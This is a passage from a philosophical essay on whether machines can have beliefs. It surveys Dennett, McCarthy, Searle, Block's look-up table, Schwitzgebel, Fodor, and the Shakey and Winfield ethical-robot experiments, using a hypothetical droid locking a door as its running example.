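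Information theory shows how much shorter the description can be. If each dot independently has a chance *e* of being wrong, the best code for the exceptions needs on average about

900 × [−*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)] bits,

plus a few more to describe the bars. That is about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong, and about 730 if 25% are wrong. At 50% it is the full 900, and the bars no longer help.

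Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of such cells. We could predict its next move by tracking a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Or we could assume that it wants to win and work out its best move from the position. The second method will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may wreck the machine, but it takes far less work.

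Attributing beliefs to a plain thermostat doesn't make its behaviour simpler to describe. If the setting is 20 degrees, all it does is turn the heating on at 19 and off at 21. Describing it as having three beliefs, a goal and a tendency to act rationally takes longer and doesn't help us predict anything more.

How much it helps to attribute beliefs and desires to the droid depends on its design. It helps no more with the reflex droid than with the thermostat. But if we know that the planner wants to avoid capture, dislikes noise and expects locked doors to stop most searchers, we can predict what it will do in circumstances we have never seen. Listing its responses one by one would take far longer, and few onlookers could follow the calculation inside it.

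In the scene itself, though, one bit is enough to record what the droid does, and no account of its beliefs and desires is shorter than that. So even on Dennett's view, which is among the most generous to machines, locking one door is not enough to make the droid a believer. An interpretationist who thinks Artoo expected the searchers to stay out must be relying on what Artoo does in the rest of the film.

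More than one pattern may fit the same behavior. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on which dot will come next. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both get rich. Suppose they are instead interpreting a woman called Ella. They ascribe somewhat different beliefs and desires to her and sometimes make different predictions, but they do about equally well over the long run. Dennett concludes that both patterns may be equally real, with no deeper fact about which beliefs are Ella's. Likewise, there might be no answer to whether Artoo expected the troopers only to stay out, or also to conclude that the building was empty.

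Millhouse (2021) proposes a test that makes the pattern depend more on the physical system. The test measures how difficult it is to interpret the system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system clearly has the pattern, a short program can do the interpreting. This test could distinguish machines that behave alike. For the planner, the program might only need to read off the chance of entry that the forward model computes. An elaborate reflex stores no such number, so the program for interpreting it would presumably have to be longer.

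### Searle's objection

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle rejected McCarthy's claim that a thermostat has beliefs. He argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, so any theory that implies thermostats have beliefs too must be false. Searle added that beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational, and that none of these descriptions makes sense for a thermostat.

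McCarthy had already chosen to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, and said he would not try to answer the objection that a machine must also do something else before it can have any. His criteria exclude some complicated things. He found it hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, which are more complex than thermostats, or perhaps to a computer's hardware without its program. Later, he compared the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. If every set we dealt with had a single member, we wouldn't bother with numbers, but a theory of numbers still has to include one.

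The 1983 text also answers Searle's best-known argument, about a person who knows no Chinese but can hold an intelligent conversation in it by following memorised rules. McCarthy thought the process of carrying out the rules might understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. If he is right, Artoo's beliefs would belong to the running program, not the circuits.

Searle's objection is still a problem for McCarthy's own definition of legitimacy, under which saying that a machine has a belief must give the same information as saying it of a person. If I tell you that my aunt believes the room is too cold, you can expect her to put on a jumper, shut a window or complain. If I tell you the same about a thermostat, you can expect it only to turn on the heating, so I seem to have given you less information.

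McCarthy could reply that the rest comes from other things we assume about my aunt, such as that she knows jumpers are warm. She and the thermostat would then share one belief, and she would have many others that the thermostat lacks. Searle's defenders could answer that nothing counts as a belief unless it is connected to other beliefs. I can hardly believe that a room is too cold if I have no idea what a room is. They and McCarthy disagree about whether we can ascribe beliefs one at a time, and facts about thermostats won't settle that.

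Dennett accepts that the thermostat is a believer of a very poor kind. He thinks we would never finish separating systems that really have beliefs from those we merely treat as having them, unless somebody decreed an answer. The differences are of degree, but so great that we can learn very little about a person's inner workings from a thermostat's. This doesn't fully answer Searle's point, since a gradual transition can have clear cases at both ends. For example, one grain of sand is not a heap, even though there is no exact number of grains at which a heap begins.

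### Is it only a fact about the observer?

McCarthy acknowledged that all six of his reasons for ascribing beliefs come from limits on what we can find out and calculate. The usefulness of ascribing beliefs therefore seems to be a fact about us. The owner of an electric blanket may need to be told what the blanket "thinks", but an engineer doesn't. It would be odd if the blanket had beliefs for the owner but not for the engineer.

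Dennett agrees that this would be intolerable. He replies that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work if we did is an objective fact. He considers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagines Martians so intelligent that they can predict everything people do from physics alone, and so have no need to treat us as believers. Dennett answers that they would still be missing something real. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares, but they wouldn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

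He then has a Martian compete with a human at prediction. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband will be home within the hour, he is bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating the path of every vehicle on the way. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires.

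McCarthy gave a reason to think that machines would face the same limits as humans. He imagined robots, made of cells in the Game of Life, that know the laws of their world and how it began. They can simulate its history, but only more slowly than it happens, so they never catch up with the present. No shortcut could work in every case, because a robot could use it to predict its own future and then do something else. McCarthy claimed, without proof, that a robot competing or cooperating with the others would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to them.

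So a droid's behavior can have an objective pattern that we capture by talking about its beliefs. Searle could accept this and still hold that believing takes more than having the pattern. Dennett's argument about the Martians doesn't rule out that position, because it starts with people, who everyone agrees have beliefs.

### The thermostat as a Bayesian reasoner

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) gives a mathematical condition for interpreting a machine's states as beliefs. The machine changes state in response to inputs, perhaps partly at random. An interpretation assigns each state a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the conditions the outside world might be in. It also includes a model of how the world changes and the inputs it sends the machine. The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires.

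Suppose that the machine is in state *y*, receives input *s* and moves to state *y*′. The condition is

*P*ᵧ(*h*, *s*) = *P*ᵧ(*s*) × *P*ᵧ′(*h*).

Here *P*ᵧ(*h*, *s*) is the probability, according to the belief assigned to *y*, that the next input will be *s* and the world will then be in condition *h*. *P*ᵧ(*s*) is the probability of the input alone, and *P*ᵧ′(*h*) is the probability of *h* according to the belief assigned to *y*′. The equation must hold for every state the machine could move to.

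In one example from Virgo and colleagues, a machine stores only the difference between how many times it has received each of two inputs. They interpret it as working out which of two biased coins is producing the inputs. A droid could contain a similar counter, which goes up by one when a patrol leaves a locked door alone and down by one when a patrol breaks in. Suppose patrols leave locked doors alone two times out of three in quiet districts and one time out of three in rough ones. We can interpret a count of *d* as the belief that the odds are 2*ᵈ* to 1 in favour of a quiet district. At a count of 3, the odds are 8 to 1. If another patrol leaves a locked door alone, Bayes' rule doubles the odds to 16 to 1, which is what the interpretation assigns to a count of 4.

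But this is not the only consistent interpretation. If we suppose instead that the chances are three in four and one in four, a count of *d* means odds of 3*ᵈ* to 1. A count of 3 then represents a confidence of about 96% that the district is quiet, rather than 89%. Nothing in the counter favours either number. The condition also doesn't require beliefs to match the actual world, because Virgo and colleagues wanted to allow for beliefs that are consistent but wrong. The counter would satisfy it even if break-ins depended only on the weather.

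A simple thermostat can satisfy the condition too. Suppose its state always matches its latest reading, and we interpret that state as certainty that the room is as the reading indicates. This is consistent if readings are never wrong in the model we ascribe to the thermostat. We could just as consistently interpret the readings as being about the water in a tank. Every machine, even a stone, also has a trivial interpretation, with a model in which there is nothing to learn and a belief that never changes.

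Another loophole concerns inputs that a machine is certain it won't receive. If it receives one, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what it should believe next, so Virgo and colleagues allow any belief. A droid that was certain nobody would open the door could believe anything once a trooper opened it, and the interpretation would still be consistent.

In another respect, the condition is too strict. Suppose the thermostat always has at least a one-in-a-million chance of ending up in each of its three states, whatever the reading and its current state. The equation must then hold with each of them as *y*′, and only the belief of *y*′ differs between these cases, so all three states must have the same belief. A tiny amount of noise would therefore deprive the thermostat of its beliefs about the temperature, although its owner might never notice a difference. Virgo and colleagues suggest that similar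 conditions should exist for approximate reasoning, and these might avoid the problem.

Even if we allowed approximation, we still couldn't tell which of several consistent interpretations is correct, because the machine's inner workings fit them all. Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that facts from outside the machine could settle the question, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected it to do.

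## The look-up table that always answers correctly

A thermostat does so little that several interpretations fit it equally well. But even a machine that did everything a believer would do might not believe anything. The philosopher Ned Block described the standard example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

Block argued against a view of intelligence that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought human judges were too easy to fool. One simple program imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considered a stricter version with no judge, under which a machine is intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason, if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone might type.

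This version is hard to refute. A good actor can fake pain without feeling any, but it seems that nobody could fake intelligence perfectly without being intelligent. Block's machine is supposed to be a counterexample.

English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. Suppose a huge team of programmers lists every one in which the second speaker's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that start with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that start with all three lines, and so on. A more compact version stores the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply for each thing the person might say at each point.

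The machine would always reply sensibly, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation while only one was intelligent, because they produce their behaviour differently. He calls this doctrine psychologism. His argument is about intelligence, but he adds in a note that the machine has no mental states, which would mean it has no beliefs.

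### A table for the droid

Suppose a droid has ten sensors that each report yes or no, for example on whether the bolt is across or someone is in the alley. At any moment there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of readings. Over twenty steps, the number of possible histories is

1,024²⁰ = 2²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

The engineers write down what the mind-reader, the most sophisticated of the four droids, would do after each history. They also need a row for every shorter history, but this makes the table only about 0.1% longer. The table droid keeps a record of its readings, finds the matching row and takes the action listed there.

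This droid passes every test that the mind-reader passes, even surprise ones, because the table covers everything the sensors could register.

It is much less clear that the droid expects anything. When the patrol appears, the droid looks up the matching row and locks the door. The instruction in the next two rows is to keep still, the second time as the trooper tries the handle. None of these rows contains a prediction of what the trooper will do. If he broke in, the droid would find a row with the instruction to jump back and beep, and an onlooker would think it was surprised. But the droid would have made no prediction for the break-in to contradict, whereas the planner would already have calculated a 10% chance of entry.

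The droid's place in the table does carry information. If it has reached a row for a history in which the bolt has just closed, then the door is locked. But about 8 × 10⁵⁹ of the twenty-step histories end with the bolt across, and their rows need not share any feature that the droid uses. As in the elaborate reflex, each row works independently of the others.

Ten sensors are very few, but Block argues that a table could also control a robot with senses as good as ours. He imagines Martians whose eyes send their brains pictures made of black and white dots, like those in a newspaper. Nobody would call them unintelligent for that reason. Yet there are only finitely many such pictures, so programmers could in principle list every sequence of them that could occur in a given time.

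### Could the table exist?

The droid's table could not exist in full. Even at one atom per row, it would need about ten billion times as many atoms as the Earth contains. A table for hour-long conversations would be far larger. Block assumes, arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

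Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This seems right. If believing just meant having certain dispositions, anything with those dispositions would believe, including things that could never exist. But the size of the table still matters when we investigate a real droid. If the droid responds sensibly to long and varied sequences of events, we can be confident that it isn't using a complete table, so behaviour can be excellent evidence of how a droid works inside, even if belief is more than behaviour.

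Small tables are also possible. Over three steps, the ten sensors have 2³⁰ possible histories, or about 1.07 billion. If each row only records whether to lock the door, it needs one bit, and the table takes up about 134 megabytes.

Dennett suggested to Block that a machine should count as intelligent only if it also avoids an exponential explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Block answered that Dennett was conceding his point, since this sets a condition on how the machine works inside. He also thought the condition was ambiguous. If a machine only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a table might qualify, as the three-step one does for its short task. If it must avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human thinking may also work only on small enough problems.

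The table droid also runs out of rows after the twentieth step, but someone who believes that a door is locked can still mention it next week. The engineers could make the table longer, although for a droid that takes one step a second for a day, the number of histories has about 260,000 digits. Block points out that people don't last forever either, so a table could in principle cover a whole lifetime. He accepts that people could perhaps go on indefinitely if they never died and had unlimited memory, whereas a table of fixed length could not. But he argues that we can't say this without talking about the mechanisms that would use the extra memory, which a behaviourist can't do.

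### Who did the thinking?

According to Block, all the intelligence the machine shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun and put it on the list. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, which makes him look like a genius to anyone who doesn't know his method.

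We could try to say the same of any machine, since somebody designed it. Block answers that engineers could also build in general methods of learning and solving problems, and that whatever the machine then worked out would be its own achievement. The droids differ in this respect, because the planner's engineer need not have imagined a chase like this one, whereas somebody had to choose an action for this exact sequence of readings before the table droid could use it.

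But if the engineers did the thinking, it still isn't clear who expects the trooper to walk past. The engineer who filled in the row may have thought that a patrol would probably leave the door alone, but that was a thought about one of 10⁶⁰ possible cases, and the engineer may have died long before this patrol set out. At the time of the search, there may be nobody who expects anything of this trooper. So the engineers' thinking may explain why the droid does so well, but it doesn't identify anyone other than the droid who holds the belief.

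Block's verdict doesn't really depend on the programmers either. He says the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because it processes information in such an elementary way. He can't say exactly what kind of richness it lacks, though he suspects it has something to do with applying abstract principles. He doesn't think he needs to, because we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better one. This is fair if the table's lack of intelligence is as clear as the paper clip's lack of life, but people who think belief is a matter of dispositions won't agree that it is.

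### Schwitzgebel's defence of the surface

They can say that the table droid has the dispositions of a believer, and that believing is nothing more than having those dispositions. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has defended a view of this kind for more than twenty years. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) uses the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. People who believe this tend to say so when asked, look in the fridge when they want a beer, feel surprised if there is none, and conclude that there is beer in the house. Such dispositions make up a stereotype, and having the belief means matching the stereotype well enough.

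No single disposition is essential to a belief. Joe may be too stingy to tell a thirsty guest about the beer he has, but his stinginess explains his silence, so the silence doesn't count against his believing that the beer is there. If someone matches only part of the stereotype and has no such excuse, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether they hold the belief.

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel calls the wider family of views superficialism. Superficialists hold that whether something has a belief depends entirely on facts that are fairly easy to observe, and not on its inner architecture. Behaviourists are superficialists, as are interpretationists like Dennett. On their views, a thing made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it would always act and react like a person who believes this. Schwitzgebel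 assumes such a thing is physically impossible, but like Block he is interested in what is conceivable. His own version also counts conscious experiences and inferences as part of the surface.

He argues that superficialism fits our intuitions. If an alien recoiled in horror at an advertisement for plaid dungarees, would buy a pair only as a joke and thought less of anyone who wore them, most of us would say it believed they were hideous, even if its inner architecture were as different from ours as possible. We wouldn't say the same of a creature with an architecture just like ours if it had no tendency to avoid plaid dungarees, criticise them or agree with people who did, whatever was in its head.

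Block could accept both verdicts. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals although their psychology works differently, and he says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that at least one way of working inside rules out intelligence, so the alien doesn't settle the case of the table droid. Schwitzgebel also stipulates that the alien has the feelings and makes the inferences that a human would, which nobody has stipulated for the table droid. On his version of superficialism, something with no experiences could be at most a borderline believer, whereas a behaviourist would count the table droid as a full believer.

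Schwitzgebel's next argument is about what we need the word "belief" for. Suppose your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Your friend Jordan has the same dispositions but a different inner architecture, so we say that Jordan "schmelieves" it. You would soon want a word for what they have in common, and Schwitzgebel suggests "lululieve". It would be more useful than the other two words, because you could apply it to new acquaintances without knowing how they work inside, and you would still learn what you wanted to know, such as which birthday presents to avoid. He concludes that "lululieve" is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believe" all along.

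This shows that a word for the shared pattern would be useful, but not that we could do without the narrower words. Someone making tea for guests may need only the word "sweetener", but a guest with diabetes needs to know whether it is sugar. Whether the droid believes or schmelieves that the door will hold makes no difference to a trooper who wants to know what the droid will do next. An engineer needs to know which it is to predict what the droid will do after the twentieth step, or to correct it if patrols change their habits.

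Schwitzgebel also compares beliefs with personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act, feel and think as extraverts do. Something in the brain makes people extraverted, but a being with the same dispositions and a very different brain would be just as extraverted. Schwitzgebel thinks the same is true of belief. We can still say that people act as they do because of what they believe, just as we say that a glass broke because it was fragile.

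### The case for looking inside

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, reply that a fragile glass breaks only when something hits it. Likewise, a disposition leads to an action only when some event in the mind triggers it, and they think that event is the activation of a representation. They accept that traits can help us predict what people do. If we know that Barack Obama is conscientious, we might expect him to keep his sink free of dirty dishes. But his conscientiousness is not an item in his mind that interacts with other items to move his hands. They think beliefs must be such items because beliefs combine to produce new beliefs.

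Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum support this with experiments. People sort a pack of cards faster and with fewer mistakes when told to pick out the spades and clubs than when told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though these are the same cards. They explain the difference by the form in which people represent the task, since the second form contains negations that take time to process. Dispositionalists could say that believing you have the second task partly consists in being disposed to sort slowly, but that would not explain why people sort more slowly.

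In another study, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had people turn knobs for no purpose, then paid them to tell others it was fun. Those who got $1 later said they liked the task more than those who got $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while people who lied for $1 had no such excuse and came to believe the task had been fun to avoid thinking badly of themselves. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that regularities like this one are far from obvious and that a theory of belief should explain them. They hold that beliefs are relations to structured representations, and that psychology discovers which relations these are.

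Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* that this assumes too much about how the mind is built. A person who believes that a door is locked also seems to believe that this door is locked, that at least one door is locked, and that nobody can simply walk in. It is hard to say which of these beliefs are stored and which one led the person to sit down. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments could help answer these questions, because using a stored belief should usually take less time than inferring a new one. For example, most people would judge more quickly that there are eight planets than that there are fewer than 127.

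They also disagree about in-between cases. Someone reads an email saying that a bridge is closed, but sets off towards it as usual and remembers the email only on the way. Schwitzgebel says that this person only partly matches the stereotype of someone who believes the bridge is closed. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that the person had stored the belief but failed to retrieve it, which at least suggests why a reminder would have worked.

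The experiments are good evidence that human beliefs involve structured representations. Applying the result to droids requires the further assumption that belief must be the same in everything as it is in humans. Schwitzgebel rejects this assumption because a science of the human mind may describe only one kind of believer. Taken strictly, the assumption would exclude even the planner. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's list of regularities includes discomfort at evidence against a belief, and the planner would revise its estimate of the lock without any discomfort. They could relax the list for machines, but they would then have to say which items matter.

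The table droid could also imitate all these results. With suitable sensors and enough rows, it would sort slowly when the instructions contained negations, and would say that it had enjoyed turning knobs for $1. We can learn about the structure of human minds from these experiments only because we can dismiss the idea that people are look-up tables. Block thought we could dismiss it, because the alternative is that somebody long ago recorded his arguments and your objections to them, and put both in your brain.

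### Does the wiring matter?

Functionalists disagree about the table. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, describes a version in which a computer running a workbook of spreadsheets replaces your brain. The first column lists every possible state of your senses, and the second gives the signals to send to your muscles. The third says which spreadsheet to open next, so the system keeps track of what has happened so far. Your body would behave exactly as it would have if your brain still controlled it.

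This system might have no mind according to what Pelczar calls mainstream functionalism, because its processing between input and output differs so much from the brain's. Pelczar defends input-output functionalism, the view that internal wiring is irrelevant. On this view, if you believe voles are mammals, then so does anything that controls a body and has the same input-output properties as your brain. The view differs slightly from behaviourism because it requires something that does the job of a brain, and the spreadsheets meet that requirement.

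If we replaced the circuits in Artoo's dome with a look-up table that gave the same output for every input, Pelczar would say that Artoo's beliefs had not changed. A mainstream functionalist would doubt that Artoo still had any. Neither could support their view by pointing to anything Artoo did afterwards.

An interpretationist who looks only at behaviour should side with Pelczar, because a few beliefs and desires sum up what the table droid would do in 10⁶⁰ histories. Dennett could disagree, given the condition he proposed to Block. A representationalist would say the droid expects nothing, because no row it uses represents the searchers staying outside.

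The engineers could add forecasts to the look-up table without making the droid calculate anything. Suppose patrols are completely predictable, and next to each action the engineers write what the searchers will do if the droid takes it. Every forecast comes true, but the droid never consults them, so they are no more its beliefs than a tide table's figures are the table's beliefs.

Now suppose the table no longer lists actions. For each history, it gives only two forecasts, one for locking the door and one for leaving it unlocked, and the droid picks the action with the better forecast. The droid still looks everything up, but it now locks the door because the table forecasts that this will keep the searchers out. If an engineer changed that forecast to "they come in", the droid would stop locking the door. A representationalist could reasonably say that this droid expects the searchers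 to stay out. After all, a sailor who has memorised the tide table believes that the tide turns at six, although she didn't work it out and may not know why. But she can also use what she remembers to plan a swim or warn a friend, whereas the droid uses its forecasts only to decide whether to lock a door.

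## Shakey and other robots that work out what will happen

To learn what a droid believes, a representationalist has to find inner states that stand for doors and searchers, then see whether the droid uses them to decide what to do. Such states were easy to find in Shakey, an early robot, because its engineers had written them as sentences. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California worked on Shakey from 1966 to 1972 and gave it that name because its television camera shook when it moved.

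Shakey was a wheeled platform about three feet long, with a camera, a range-finder and whisker-like touch sensors. It drove around a few rooms pushing boxes, while a large computer elsewhere did the planning and sent it commands by radio. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints SRI's technical reports on the second, more advanced version, which dates from 1971.

### A world written in sentences

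Shakey's model of its world was a list of statements in predicate calculus, a notation for logic. Three of them might be:

- type(d1, door)
- joinsrooms(d1, r1, r2)
- doorstatus(d1, open)

In English, d1 is a door, it joins rooms r1 and r2, and it is open. For the experiments SRI filmed, the list began with 170 statements about doors, walls, rooms, boxes and the robot itself. The notation could also express general statements and alternatives, such as that a box is in either of two rooms.

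Shakey kept an estimate of how far off its recorded position might be. The estimate grew each time it moved, and when it became too large, Shakey took a picture of a nearby corner or doorway to work out where it was. It kept no such estimate for doors, and recorded each one only as open, closed or unknown. It could not represent that a door was probably open, whereas the planner droid puts a number on the chance that searchers will come in.

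A program called STRIPS did the planning. It had a three-part description of each action Shakey could take. For going through door *d* from room *r* to room *s*, the parts were:

- preconditions: the robot is in *r*, and *d* connects *r* to *s*;
- deletions: any statement about which room the robot is in;
- additions: the robot is in *s*.

*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) uses a version of this action that also requires the door to be open.

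In a small example from Nilsson's collection, Shakey is in room R1, a box is in R2, door D1 connects the two rooms, and the goal is to have a box in R1. STRIPS first tries to prove from its list that the goal is already met. When it can't, it looks for an action whose additions would help, and finds that Shakey could push the box through D1. Shakey would have to be in R2 to do that, so being in R2 becomes a new goal. Going through D1 would achieve it, and the preconditions for that action are already on the list.

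STRIPS can now work forwards. It makes a new list by deleting the statement that the robot is in R1 and adding the statement that it is in R2. It then updates the list in the same way for the push. Before Shakey sets off, STRIPS has a two-step plan and a description of the world at each stage.

Another program, PLANEX, carried out the plan and checked at each point whether the rest of it would still work. Fikes explains how to find what has to be true for this. At the end of the plan, it is whatever makes the goal true. At each earlier point, it is the preconditions of the next action, plus anything needed later that this action won't supply. If the door must be open, the plan for fetching the box gives:

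| Point in the plan | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Before going through D1 | The robot is in R1, the box is in R2, D1 connects them, D1 is open |
| Before pushing the box back | The robot is in R2, the box is in R2, D1 connects R2 to R1, D1 is open |
| At the end | The box is in R1 |

After every action, PLANEX looked for the latest point in the plan at which it could prove everything required, and continued from there. If the box was already in R1, Shakey could stop. If a push failed and left the box in R2, Shakey could try again. If PLANEX found no such point, it called STRIPS to make a new plan.

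### When the door has closed

Suppose somebody has closed D1 since Shakey last updated its list. PLANEX compares the plan with the list, not with the door, so it finds nothing wrong. Shakey drives to the doorway, finds the door closed and changes the entry. Both steps of the plan need D1 to be open, so STRIPS has to look for a new plan. This example has no other route between the rooms, and none of the actions SRI described for STRIPS opened a door, so Shakey would be stuck.

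Fikes gives a longer scenario in which Shakey can take another route, though he is describing what he expected the robot to do, not a recorded run. Shakey has to push three boxes together, and one of them is in the next room. Its list wrongly shows the door to that room as open. When Shakey finds the door closed, it corrects the list and makes a new plan, which takes it through a third room to the box and back the same way.

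SRI planned a similar test, which the team later carried out and filmed. The experimenters would block a door with a box while Shakey was on its way there. Shakey would take a picture, add the obstacle to its list as BOX3, record that the door was blocked, and go round through another room. It would also assume, without evidence, that it could push the box.

The opposite error might last much longer. If the list showed D1 as closed when it was open, STRIPS would plan routes that avoided D1, and Shakey might never go there and discover the mistake.

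In the filmed test, Shakey had to block a doorway with a box, which is about as close as it came to Artoo's situation. Afterwards its list would include a statement that the door was blocked, and STRIPS would not plan a route through it. But the list had no category for people, and the description of blocking a door included nothing about keeping anyone out. So Shakey could represent something like the door being locked, but not what searchers would do or think.

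### The belief box

The best-known representationalist, the philosopher Jerry Fodor, held that we think in an inner language with its own words and grammar. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he wrote that to believe something is to have a symbol that means it in your "belief box". The box stands for how you use the symbol, not for a place in the brain. A symbol is in your belief box if you reason from it and act on it as people do with their beliefs. If the same symbol were in your desire box, you would try to bring about what it means.

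Shakey is close to a literal version of this. If the statement that the robot is in R2 was on Shakey's list, STRIPS treated it as a fact. If someone typed in a request for the robot to go to R2, the same statement became a goal, and STRIPS searched for a way to make it true. STRIPS could also list the statement as something that should be true by a later stage of the plan. A representationalist could reasonably call this an expectation, especially since PLANEX then checked whether the actions had produced the results the plan needed.

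Fodor thought that thoughts have the structure of sentences, partly because some abilities come in pairs. Anyone who can think that the trooper saw the droid can also think that the droid saw the trooper. We can explain this if both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order. Shakey could represent the robot in R1 with the box in R2, and it could also represent the robot in R2 with the box in R1, because both representations used the same parts.

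The false statement about D1 also functioned as a false belief. It explains why Shakey drove up to a closed door, and Shakey dropped it after finding the door closed.

However, Shakey could do very little with its sentences. If I think a door is open, I may conclude that the cat could get out or that people in the corridor can hear me, but Shakey could conclude only that it might drive through. Fodor could not have rejected Shakey for this alone, because he argued that what a thought means does not depend on which other thoughts it is connected to. Those who agree with Searle's defenders that nobody can have a belief in isolation will be less impressed by Shakey, though it had many more connections than a thermostat.

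Dennett objected that some beliefs don't seem to be stored as sentences at all. In 1978 he quoted a chess programmer's complaint that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know about the program, but nothing inside it represented the idea. Similarly, Shakey acts as if boxes stay where they are when it leaves the room. It has no statement that they do, and it acts this way only because going through a door doesn't delete any of its statements about boxes. Fodor replied that his theory requires sentences for what a system is thinking about, but not for the rules it thinks by. So he could accept that Shakey has a belief about where BOX1 is, while denying that it believes boxes stay put.

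### Renaming the symbol for a locked door

People can easily read too much into a statement like "doorstatus(d1, open)" because it contains English words. The AI researcher Drew McDermott warned about this in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). If a programmer calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, he may mislead other people and above all himself. McDermott advised him to call it G0034 instead and see whether he could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding. According to *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has since listed such names among the fallacies in how people think about AI.

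Shakey's system already generated its own names for doors, such as d1. A separate entry let people call the same door "halldoor". But the words "door" and "open" came from the programmers. Shakey had no word for a locked door. An engineer could add one and follow McDermott's advice by calling it G0037. The engineer could also replace each of the system's other words with a number, using the same number wherever that word appears.

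Shakey would behave exactly as before. STRIPS proves things by matching symbols with one another, and what the symbols look like doesn't affect the proofs. So the word "locked" never made the symbol about locked doors, and if G0037 is about them, something else must make it so.

The obvious reply is that the symbol's meaning depends on how Shakey uses it. Shakey adds G0037 to its list when a sensor detects that the bolt is across, plans other routes while G0037 is on the list, and removes G0037 if the bolt moves back. We could discover all this without knowing what the programmers called the symbol, just as linguists work out what a word in an unfamiliar language means by observing when people say it and what they do next.

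This reply depends on the robot having a camera and wheels. If STRIPS ran on a computer with no robot attached, its statements and proofs would fit islands joined by ferry routes just as well as rooms joined by doors. A locked door would be a route that was out of service. Once the program controls a robot that drives up to doors and photographs them, the island interpretation no longer makes sense of what it does. Similarly, as Dennett's thermostat gained more ways to sense and act, it became harder to use for anything but heating a room.

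The way a robot uses a symbol may not settle exactly what the symbol means. Before driving in a straight line, Shakey could check a picture of the floor ahead for changes in brightness that might be obstacles. When SRI first ran this program with the camera at a steep angle, the texture of the floor tiles caused false alarms. We could say that Shakey wrongly represented an obstacle, or that it correctly represented a change in brightness. Its behaviour fits both descriptions, and philosophers who want to say what gives a symbol its content have to explain which is right.

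### A robot that tries out its moves

Some robots anticipate events without using sentences. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a simulator containing itself, the robots near it and the floor they were driving on. They wanted to find out whether a robot that could predict harm to others would act to prevent it, even at some risk to itself.

According to Robohub, the simulator runs alongside the robot's ordinary control program and tests about 30 possible next actions every half-second. It rules out those that would end badly, and the control program chooses from the rest.

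Winfield and his colleagues illustrate the idea with a person walking towards a hole. They score the result of each action for the robot and for the person, with 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling in. If the robot stands still or goes left, it stays safe (0) but the person falls in (10). If it goes straight ahead, both fall in (10 each). If it goes right, it bumps into the person (4 each). The robot considers its own safety only if the person would be equally safe whatever it did. Here the person's safety depends on the robot's action, so it goes right because 4 is the best available result for the person.

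In the trials, a second robot took the place of the person, and part of the floor counted as a hole. The second robot could not detect the hole, but it turned aside to avoid collisions, so the first robot could save it by getting in its way. When one robot was in danger, the first robot headed it off.

The researchers then sent two robots towards the hole at once. The first robot sometimes saved one of them and occasionally saved both, but in 14 of 33 runs it saved neither. Winfield's *On internal models, part 2* (2014) shows one of these failures and describes the robot's behaviour as dithering. The robot simulated its options again every half-second and wasn't bound by its previous choice. It could set off towards one robot, then turn back because the other now seemed easier to reach.

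In these failures, the robot may have correctly predicted at each moment what every available action would lead to, and still reached nobody in time.

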